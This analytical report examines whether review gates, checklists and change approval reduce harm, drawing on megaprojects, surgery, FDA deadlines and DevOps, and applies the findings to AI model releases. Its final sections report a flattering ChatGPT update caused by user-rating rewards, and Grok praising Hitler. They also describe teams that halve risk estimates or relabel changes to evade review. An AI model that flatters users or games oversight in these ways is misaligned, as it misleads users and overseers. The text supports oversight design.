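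Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that scope changes, bad weather and difficult ground raise costs. But they argue that bias is the "root cause", because planners know such things happen and keep allowing too little for them. If the errors were honest, they say, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, but 86% of the transport projects in their original data went over budget.

That argument proves less than they claim, because the 86% figure doesn't show how much of the error is bias. Competition for funds can leave the winning estimates too low even when planners are honest. Costs can also exceed the most likely figure by more than they can fall below it. A road that will most likely cost £100 million might cost £90 million if all goes well and £200 million if it doesn't, so an engineer who honestly reports the most likely cost will be too low more often than too high. These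 two effects probably couldn't produce a figure as high as 86%, and some planners have admitted in interviews to skewing their numbers.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a cause. Mott MacDonald found that the biggest contributor to overruns in most cases was an inadequate business case, which left the project's scope or requirements unclear. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui could cite this as evidence for scope change, and Flyvbjerg could ask why planners kept submitting vague business cases and expecting them to hold. The cause makes little difference to setting the percentage, because past overruns include the effects of both. It matters more when a government decides what else to do, such as paying for better ground surveys or punishing people who mislead it.

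They also disagree about whether the method works in practice. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui pointed to the Edinburgh tram, which cost more than its reference class forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the forecast was a P80, which one project in five should exceed, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. Tim Themsen, in a 2019 case study of a Danish rail signalling project, also concluded that reference class forecasting had been inaccurate. A single case can show why a forecast went wrong, such as having too few similar earlier projects to draw on, but not how often such forecasts are wrong.

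Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that a dozen independent evaluations support the method, but according to Park, most earlier studies were retrospective. They tested the method's predictions on completed projects, so no sponsor could react to it. Park's study is more useful than its weak before-and-after comparison might suggest, because its sponsors were working under the rule with money at stake.

Everyone who wrote the reply had published work based on the data, theories or methods under attack. Oxford Global Projects, which updated the transport percentages for the government, uses a database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's. Much of the favourable evidence therefore comes from people with a stake in the method.

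### When the estimate is deliberately low

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg, who both advocated reference class forecasting, disagreed about whether it works against strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main reason for bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should also reduce deliberate bias, as long as an independent agency does the check, because the forecast is based on past results rather than the sponsor's reasoning.

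Park concludes that the British results support Kahneman's view. They are consistent with it, but Park did not measure which of the original estimates were dishonest, and a fall in overruns could come entirely from correcting the honest ones. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg may also disagree less than it seems, because Flyvbjerg doubted that planners who wanted a low number would choose to use a tool that gave them a high one, and a compulsory rule removes that choice.

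Sponsors can follow the rule and still defeat the correction by lowering the estimate it multiplies. Park cites an objection from the project management writer Stephen Jenner that sponsors will become more optimistic once they expect a correction. Suppose the specialist hospital's sponsor believes it can win approval only at £100 million. If it expects a 51% addition, it can submit an estimate of £66 million, which the correction raises to about £100 million. The sponsor could also cut the addition from 51% to 24% by calling the hospital a standard building, and cut it further by claiming that more of the risks are under control.

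British sponsors do not seem to have cancelled out the correction completely. If they had, overruns in Park's sample should have stayed high, and fewer than half of the projects should have finished within their P50 budgets. Sponsors may still have cancelled out part of the correction, or done so on the projects they cared about most, and the averages would not show it.

Such shading can eventually show up in new data. Oxford Global Projects measures overruns from the sponsor's basic estimate, before any contingency, so if sponsors submit lower estimates, the recorded overruns will grow and the next set of percentages will rise. Nine out of ten of its 202 British road projects went over that estimate, by an average of 20%. The international road data go back to 1954, and the published summary does not separate British projects from before and after 2003, so readers can't tell from it whether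 sponsors responded to the rule. The feedback is also slow. The transport department took 16 years to update its first percentages, which date from 2004.

An AI developer could get around a fixed correction to its risk estimates in the same way. If reviewers always doubled the figure from the team that wants to release a model, the team could halve it first. Reviewers would have to examine the original estimate and the tests behind it, and they could not wait 16 years to find out whether the team had understated the risk.

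## Experiments and field studies on training, checklists and deadlines

Nobody knows how the Norwegian and British projects would have turned out without the checks. Researchers can better estimate a check's effect by giving it to some people and not to others, or by comparing the same hospitals before and after they adopt it. Psychologists, surgeons and political scientists have used these methods to test several tools that a gate could use. The outcomes they measured range from students' confidence in a plan to patient deaths.

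### Training against confirmation bias

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers had warned that seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold. A business-school exercise called Carter Racing disguises the decision to launch as one about motor racing. A student leading a racing team must either enter a race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a large and certain cost. Racing pays better if failure is unlikely. One graph plots past engine failures against temperature and looks inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. The student must compare the two to see that the engine will almost certainly fail at that day's temperature.

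In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used this exercise to test training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. The participants were 290 graduate students at the business school HEC Paris. The training was an 80- to 100-minute video game about searching for a missing neighbour. After each level, players get feedback on their bias and practise looking for evidence that would prove an idea wrong. Some students played before they were given the Carter case, and others were due to play afterwards. The case came up unannounced in an ordinary class with different teachers, so students had no reason to connect it with the game.

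Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained ones. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described the trained students as 29% less likely to race. The journal's current abstract gives 19% and doesn't explain the change. The lower figure fits the percentages, since the gap of 13.4 points is 19% of 72.2. The training seems to have changed decisions, although most trained students still wrongly chose to race.

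It is less clear how long the effect lasts. The trained students played the game an average of 18 days before the case, but 125 of them played up to 11 days before and 57 played at least six weeks before. In the first group 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% in the second. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups. But the second group isn't clearly different from the untrained students either, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between them more than one time in five.

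The students also chose their own training sessions, so more careful people may have signed up for the early ones. Trained students scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, though the game itself might have caused that. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score and for grades. It was larger among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained students chose to race. Students who signed up for nearly the same dates were probably similar, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

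A more serious problem is that the only right answer in this case is the cautious one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. They wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. That pattern fits people who had become less keen on racing at least as well as people who had spotted the danger. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not account for the result, but this does not rule out greater caution, because someone can prefer the safe option without feeling unsure. A second case, in which withdrawing was the mistake, would help to separate better judgement from greater caution. The difference matters to gatekeepers because a reviewer who always votes to wait will block sound releases as well as premature ones.

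Earlier experiments give the training some support. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions. Improved Decision Making With A Single Training Intervention*, found medium to large reductions in bias after a single game or video, but they measured bias with test questions. No independent team seems to have published a replication of the Carter Racing result. The students in that study also had no launch date to meet and no colleagues who wanted to race, so it has little bearing on strategic misrepresentation.

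### Questions for the reviewer

Training depends on people correcting their own bias. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011), in *Before You Make That Big Decision*, thought this mostly hopeless, but believed that people can spot bias in others. They wrote a checklist of twelve questions for an executive who has to approve a team's proposal. The executive answers the first three alone and puts others to the team. The questions include, in paraphrase:

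- Could self-interest have led the team into error?
- Did anyone on the team disagree?
- Where did the numbers come from?
- Is the worst case bad enough?

The question about disagreement is useful because a team that reports none on a hard decision may have discouraged it. The question about numbers checks for anchoring, in which an early figure, such as a guess or last year's total, shapes every later estimate. Another question is whether the team is being too cautious, so the checklist can also catch errors in that direction.

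Most of the questions address honest mistakes. Only the one about self-interest covers the possibility that the team has deliberately slanted its account, and an executive who suspects this still needs evidence from outside the team.

The main evidence offered for this kind of review is a survey by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, reported in McKinsey Quarterly's *The case for behavioral strategy* (2010). They asked managers about 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, such as acquisitions and new products, and about their use of 17 practices in making them. Eight of the practices concerned analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's. Differences in process explained six times as much of the variation in results as differences in analysis. Decisions in the top quarter for process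 earned a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter.

The same comparison for analysis gives 5.3 points. By this measure analysis matters almost as much as process, though by the first it hardly matters. The effects of process and analysis are hard to separate because almost no decisions combined a very strong process with very poor analysis. A company therefore can't use the survey to estimate what it would gain by improving its process alone.

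The survey also can't show that either practice changed any decisions or caused the higher reported returns. Managers described the process after they knew how the decision had turned out, and those whose acquisitions succeeded may remember a franker debate than took place. Companies with abler staff may also both argue more openly and earn more. Lovallo and Sibony adjusted for industry, region and company size, which would not remove that difference. To establish cause, a company could choose at random which proposals go through the full review and compare the results.

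Later work has not closed this gap. *Behavioral strategy in the wild* (Borchardt, Kamzabek and Lovallo, 2022) describes businesses and armed forces that used such techniques successfully, but states that "no causal claims can be made". One example is the investor Warren Buffett, who has assigned separate groups to argue for and against an acquisition and paid a bonus to the side that prevailed. Unlike a list of questions, this gives someone a reason to oppose the sponsor. But Buffett's success could have many other causes, and nobody knows how the same acquisitions would have gone without the group arguing against them.

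### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is meant to draw objections from the team itself. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the method. The leader tells the team to assume that the project has failed badly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave unsaid out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has a full list. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

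In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. During the pre-mortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. Stories like this explain why people like the method, but people are more likely to retell the pre-mortems that helped, so the stories don't show how often it works.

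Collins calls the research on premortems "thin" in *The premortem*. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out that people in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, but the experiment did not assess whether those reasons were any good.

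Several later experiments measured people's confidence in a plan. Beth Veinott, Klein and a colleague asked 178 students to assess a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and a pre-mortem might also lower confidence in good plans. In the flu experiment, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group once the students had proposed solutions. A team could therefore regain confidence because of fixes that nobody has tested.

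There is better evidence that pre-mortems produce useful ideas. Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a pre-mortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found more risks that were both creative and plausible in the pre-mortem teams' lists. Those teams also proposed better changes to the plan and were more likely to name the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the scenario was based on. No team carried out its plan, so the study does not show whether pre-mortems improve a project's outcome.

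*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of pre-mortem experiments, four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, but it also made them more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as research or revising a prediction. The participants were individuals working on small personal tasks, so an engineering team might respond differently. In field exercises with 52 army cadets, teams that held a pre-mortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military method for reviewing a plan, and they took no longer.

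Even an effective pre-mortem may come too late to affect a go/no-go decision. Koller and Lovallo, who both advise companies on investment decisions, say that teams hold pre-mortems after deciding to proceed, to reduce a project's risks without reopening the decision. They think people speak more freely at that point because nobody hears a listed risk as an attack on the project. To use the answers as evidence at a gate, a developer would have to hold the pre-mortem before the decision, when people might be less candid.

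### Surgical checklists

The evidence about harm is much better in surgery, because hospitals count deaths. Staff go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Like stage gates, these checks come before steps that are hard to undo. They include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and later counting the instruments and sponges.

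Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist, and in 2010 Ontario's government began to require hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals.

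| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before adoption | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after adoption | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The Ontario percentages are adjusted for differences between patients. The small fall in deaths there could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out an effect as large as the one in the first trial, but not a modest benefit, which would still be worthwhile for such a cheap intervention.

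One possible explanation is that the first trial exaggerated the effect. It had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so any other improvement during those months would have been credited to the checklist. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, dealt with part of this problem by introducing the checklist in random order across surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could be due to chance. These results make the first trial's finding on complications harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

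Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Even before they adopted the checklist, their death rate was lower than the rate the eight hospitals in the first trial reached with it. Most of the drop in deaths in that trial came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

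A third explanation is that many surgical teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the work. Nearly all the hospitals reported very high compliance, but nobody checked whether teams had really stopped to talk. In the first trial, researchers tracked six basic precautions, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, writing in the same journal issue as the Ontario study, thought the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that staff had not really used the checklist. He also thought three months was too short to introduce it properly.

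The Ontario data don't record what happened in the operating rooms, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Box-ticking is plausible partly because the eight hospitals had volunteered and had help from researchers and local leaders, while Ontario's hospitals faced a public reporting requirement that they could meet with a completed form. A release checklist could also become box-ticking if its only measure of success were the number of items staff had signed off.

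### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A check can also fail because reviewers run out of time. Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug, and patient groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge the companies fees in return for faster reviews. Since 1997, the target has been ten months for most drugs and six for the most urgently needed. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, by 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

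In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. Fourteen per cent of the deadline drugs, compared with 3% of the others, left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest that an American drug label can carry.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he is right, an approval near the deadline is normal and not a sign of unusual haste.

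Carpenter and his co-authors published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News quotes Carpenter as admitting that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings" and saying that the FDA had missed many itself. In the new figures, 15% of 88 deadline drugs had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The deadline drugs' rate was three times that of the others, down from almost five times in the original figures.

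These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large between the rates would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on classifying a handful of drugs correctly, so a dispute over a few warnings and dates could change the result. If five of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%.

A later analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. It found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both,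 they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, the agency under criticism, and Carpenter was defending his own finding.

Differences between the drugs may explain at least some of the link. Reviewers can approve a drug with clear benefits and few side effects early, while one with doubtful evidence is more likely to keep them busy until the deadline. The doubtful drug would probably cause more problems later even if nobody had rushed the review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar drugs, but they could match them only on characteristics they had recorded.

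The two sides disagree much less about timing, since even Throckmorton's objection implies that approvals cluster around the deadlines. There is good evidence that deadlines changed when the agency made its decisions, but the evidence that they made those decisions worse is disputed. The evidence of harm to patients is weaker still, because withdrawals and warnings are only signs of harm. A warning also depends on someone noticing a problem, and it may make the patients who read it safer.

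Carpenter and colleagues' explanation of how deadlines could cause harm is plausible even if their estimate of that harm is wrong. A missed deadline is immediately visible and may cost the agency money, whereas the harm from a poor approval is uncertain, hard to measure and may take years to appear. AI developers that have announced a launch date face a similar imbalance. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final stage of a review suffers most, when officials settle the label's warnings and the plan for managing the drug's risks. They accept that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

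## Change approval in continuously updated software

An AI developer may alter a model many times after launch, whereas a drug stays the same after the FDA approves it. A full review of every alteration would overwhelm the reviewers. Companies that run websites and payment systems faced this problem earlier, and many have replaced board approval of each change with automated tests and quick reversal, an approach that works best for failures that can be undone.

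### How continuous delivery works

Continuous delivery is a method of keeping software ready for release at any time. It belongs to DevOps, a movement to get the people who write software and the people who run it to work together. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) describes most of the method's parts, to which many companies add a trial on a small share of users:

1. Developers break a large feature into small changes and merge them into a shared copy of the code, ideally several times a day.
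2. Each merge sets off automated tests, and developers fix any serious fault straight away.
3. The company releases the change to a few users, perhaps 1%, before everyone else gets it.
4. Monitoring software tracks errors and alerts staff when they pass a set level.
5. If something goes wrong, staff put back the last good version, which they have stored along with its settings.

Small releases make faults easier to trace. If a site crashes after a release with one change, developers know where to look, but after a release with 200 changes they have to search for the cause.

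Trying a change on a few users first catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a service with 10 million users tries a change on 1% of them. A fault that affects one user in a thousand will hit about 100 people in the trial, and someone will probably notice. A fault that affects one in a million will most likely hit nobody until the full release, when it will reach about ten people. Ten billing errors would do little harm, but an AI model that gave ten people working help with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe.

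The older method is a change advisory board, a group from outside the development team that meets to approve or reject proposed changes. It is the nearest equivalent to a stage gate in ordinary software. Some regulations require somebody other than the author to approve each change, and DORA, a research programme on software delivery, says that a colleague on the same team can do this. The colleague may well spot bad code, but has the same deadline as the author and often the same boss, so this peer review isn't a bias check on the team's case for release.

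### DORA's evidence on outside approval

Puppet Labs, which sold software for automating IT work, analysed more than 9,200 survey responses from technical staff in 110 countries. Teams that needed outside approval released software more slowly and less often. The approval made no difference to how fast teams recovered from failures and had only a "negligible" effect on how many changes failed.

Nicole Forsgren, who worked on that survey, later led DORA. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), almost 1,000 people answered questions about their main application. DORA sorted them into four groups by speed and stability. These are the typical answers in each group:

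| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they release | Several times a day | Daily to weekly | Weekly to monthly | Monthly to every six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |
| Changes that fail | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

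DORA's respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside body or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that long waits for approval could cause failures by leading teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group.

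A 2018 book by Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, concluded that outside approval "simply doesn't work" to make systems more stable. The book's surveys don't support a conclusion that strong.

The figure of 2.6 is partly circular because approval takes time and DORA counts slow release as poor performance. A board therefore pushes its teams towards the low group even if their software never fails. For a release gate, the relevant measure is the failure rate, which the surveys recorded crudely. The 2019 scale had bands about 15 points wide, so a company that cut its failures from 14% of changes to 2% would have given the same answer both times. In the 2014 survey, the failure rate had no strong link with any particular practice, including automated testing, so that result is no more evidence against boards than against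 the alternatives.

The direction of causation is also unclear. DORA says organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If so, troubled companies would have more approval boards even if every board helped. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, and DORA suggests that heavy procedures and tightly connected systems were both to blame. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations. A company could separate them by randomly choosing which teams need outside approval, but DORA says companies won't sacrifice profits to create control groups.

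The questions were broad as well. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents said how far they agreed with statements such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation." None of the published statements on approval covers whether the reviewers had enough time, saw the test results or had ever refused a change. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and says these people probably came from organisations that already knew about DevOps. By 2019 DORA was part of Google Cloud, which sells tools for automated delivery.

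None of this is a good enough reason to keep the boards. The surveys give good reason to think that outside approval slows releases, and they did not find the safety benefit that is supposed to justify the delay.

### Boards that rarely refuse

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had better data on failures because it used firms' records of more than a million changes made in 2019. The law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), reports that 1.6% of changes caused an incident and that 14% of those incidents affected customers. Major changes caused incidents twice as often as standard ones. Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year.

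The FCA questioned whether such boards were useful. As with the Norwegian reviews, a low rejection rate could mean that teams fix or drop weak proposals before outside review. But a board that never rejects a proposal has not shown that it changes decisions. An AI developer with a similar record should have to provide examples of releases that its reviewers changed or delayed.

The same review also contains some evidence for formal oversight. Firms with longer-established governance of changes had higher success rates, as did firms with smaller, more frequent releases, according to Regulation Tomorrow. These are also correlations, and old computer systems were associated with more failures, so the better-governed firms may have had newer equipment. Still, the two findings are compatible if a firm has clear rules for sorting its changes and doesn't send every change to the same approval meeting.

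DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends that colleagues and automated tests handle most changes, with extra scrutiny for those flagged early as high-risk. The board stops checking code and weighs in on decisions that trade off "time-to-market and business risk". Whether to release a new frontier model is such a decision, so the guidance is compatible with a gate before launch, though it argues against sending every later adjustment through one.

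More code may also be reaching these checks than before. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a June and July 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). Teams that used more AI delivered software faster, reversing the previous year's result, but RedMonk (2025) notes that AI use still went with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that this was no surprise, because with constant pressure to move faster "stability kind of comes second". DORA also dropped the four performance groups in 2025, so nobody can directly update the figure of 2.6.

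### What a rollback cannot undo

The failures DORA counts are mostly outages and faults that need a quick repair. Its surveys count a change as failed whether it slowed a website for five minutes or lost a bank's records, so they can't show whether an approval board is worth having for the one disaster it might prevent in many thousands of changes. DORA's measure of recovery has a similar gap, because it covers only the time until the service works again, whether or not the people harmed by the failure have recovered.

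For an online shop, the two moments are often close together. For an AI model they can be far apart. Rollback changes which version answers the next request, but several kinds of harm outlast it:

- **Copied weights.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen them can keep running the model.
- **Disclosed information.** A user who has received instructions for making a toxin, or somebody else's private data, still has them.
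- **Completed attacks.** If a criminal has used the model to break into a hospital's computers, the data is gone and the hospital may still be locked out.
- **Harm to users.** A person who has acted on dangerous medical advice, or whose delusions the model has encouraged, does not recover when the developer restores an older version.

Models used inside a company can also have effects that remain after a rollback. For example, a model that could edit code may have introduced a security hole, which stays there until somebody finds it. Rollback also depends on noticing the problem, and users often take care to hide the worst misuse.

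The possibility of rollback should therefore change how long a developer waits. In the earlier hypothetical example, a month's delay cost $10 million and saved an expected $25 million, assuming an accident would cost $500 million. If quick rollback could limit that loss to $100 million, waiting would save only an expected $5 million, less than the delay would cost, and the developer should release. But the sponsor may overestimate how much rollback would limit the loss, so reviewers should ask for evidence that it would be that fast and would prevent that much of the harm.

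### OpenAI's delayed open-weight model

A developer cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in June, saying the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. In July, days before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote on X. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

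Of an AI developer's decisions, releasing a model's weights is the most like starting construction of a tunnel, but it is more final in one respect. A government can abandon a half-built tunnel and save the rest of the money, whereas a developer can't stop a release once many people have copied the weights.

OpenAI also adapted its testing to the decision about releasing the weights. Ordinary tests of a hosted model include the developer's safeguards, but anyone with the weights can train those away. So OpenAI's staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They reported that even this version stayed below the "High" danger level in the company's safety framework. Outside experts reviewed the method.

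The July delay shows a developer moving an announced date and giving safety as the reason, but it is much weaker evidence that a gate reduced harm. The public never had a July version to compare with the August one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra weeks changed the model or only confirmed that it was ready. They also cannot tell whether Altman had other reasons to wait. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and the delay was only about three weeks.

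### How small losses add up

Hosted models have the opposite problem, in that each change can seem too small to need a gate. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 dangerous requests it should refuse, and the last fully reviewed version refuses 96% of them. The developer updates the model every month, and an automated check passes any update whose refusal rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. Suppose each update lowers the rate by exactly one point.

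| Version | Requests refused | Loss against version before | Loss against last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last fully reviewed | 96% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 95% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 94% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 93% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 4 | 92% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Update 12 | 84% | 1 point | 12 points |

All twelve monthly updates pass, and over the year the share of the dangerous requests the model complies with rises from 4% to 16%. Each month the team can truthfully report that the update stayed within the limit. If someone notices the increase, rolling back to the previous version reverses only one of the twelve percentage points.

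A second rule would catch the decline by requiring a full review of any update that scores more than three points below the last fully reviewed version. The first three updates pass, and the fourth goes to a full review. Only a full review can set a new baseline, because otherwise the team could reset it each month and bring back the original problem. Reviewers could still let the score slide by accepting 92% as the new standard, then 88%. The developer also needs a fixed floor, such as 90%, that reviewers can't lower to approve the update they are reviewing.

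Comparing an updated model with the older version also makes a real decline easier to detect. If the developer draws 1,000 new requests for each test, chance alone will make an unchanged model appear to gain or lose at least a point about one time in four. A one-point drop is therefore weak evidence of a decline, but chance would rarely produce a four-point drop. Developers should keep a working copy of the reviewed version and run both versions on the same new requests. Reviewers can then tell whether updates made the model more vulnerable to a newly discovered attack or whether the reviewed version was just as vulnerable.

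### Which changes need a gate

A developer could sort its changes by how much harm they might do and how much of that harm it could reverse. The following division is a proposal, and no study has tested it on AI models.

| Change | Check before release |
|---|---|
| Fixes to billing, layout or speed that leave the model's answers alone | A colleague's review and automated tests |
| Small retraining or new instructions, with safety scores inside both limits and above the floor | The same, plus a trial on a few users, monitoring and a tested rollback |
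| Any update that breaches a limit or the floor | Full gate |
| Removal or weakening of a safeguard | Full gate |
| New powers, such as spending money or changing code without permission | Full gate |
| A new model, or a measured jump in a dangerous ability | Full gate |
| Publication of weights | Full gate, with tests that assume attackers will remove the safeguards |

Emergency repairs need their own rule. If a developer discovers that people are using a model to attack hospitals, it should block them at once and review the change afterwards, since a block that is too strict is easy to relax. An emergency change that loosens a safeguard should still wait for gate approval. Financial firms often skip their usual checks in a hurry, and HSF Kramer lists emergency changes among the notable sources of incidents. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency.

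The sponsor shouldn't decide which row a change belongs in. A team that wants to avoid a gate could call a new model an update, or split one large change into ten small ones, much as a sponsor in Britain could call a hospital a standard building to get a smaller correction. Automated rules can catch some of this by measuring the model's behaviour and permissions and ignoring the team's label. For the rest, reviewers from outside the team could put a random sample of the "small" changes through the full review each month.

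## Harmful or unreviewed model updates, 2025–2026

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week because it flattered users too much. The company had thought the change too subtle to announce. In July, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had to stop its chatbot Grok from posting on the social network X after a change to the code around the model led the bot to praise Hitler. Both companies were changing products already in use and later explained what had gone wrong, so outsiders can consider whether a bias check would have helped.

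### How OpenAI released a flattering model

AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. In the longer of its two accounts of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

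The problem arose in training, when OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

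OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each of them beneficial. It then tested the combined model in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
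| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

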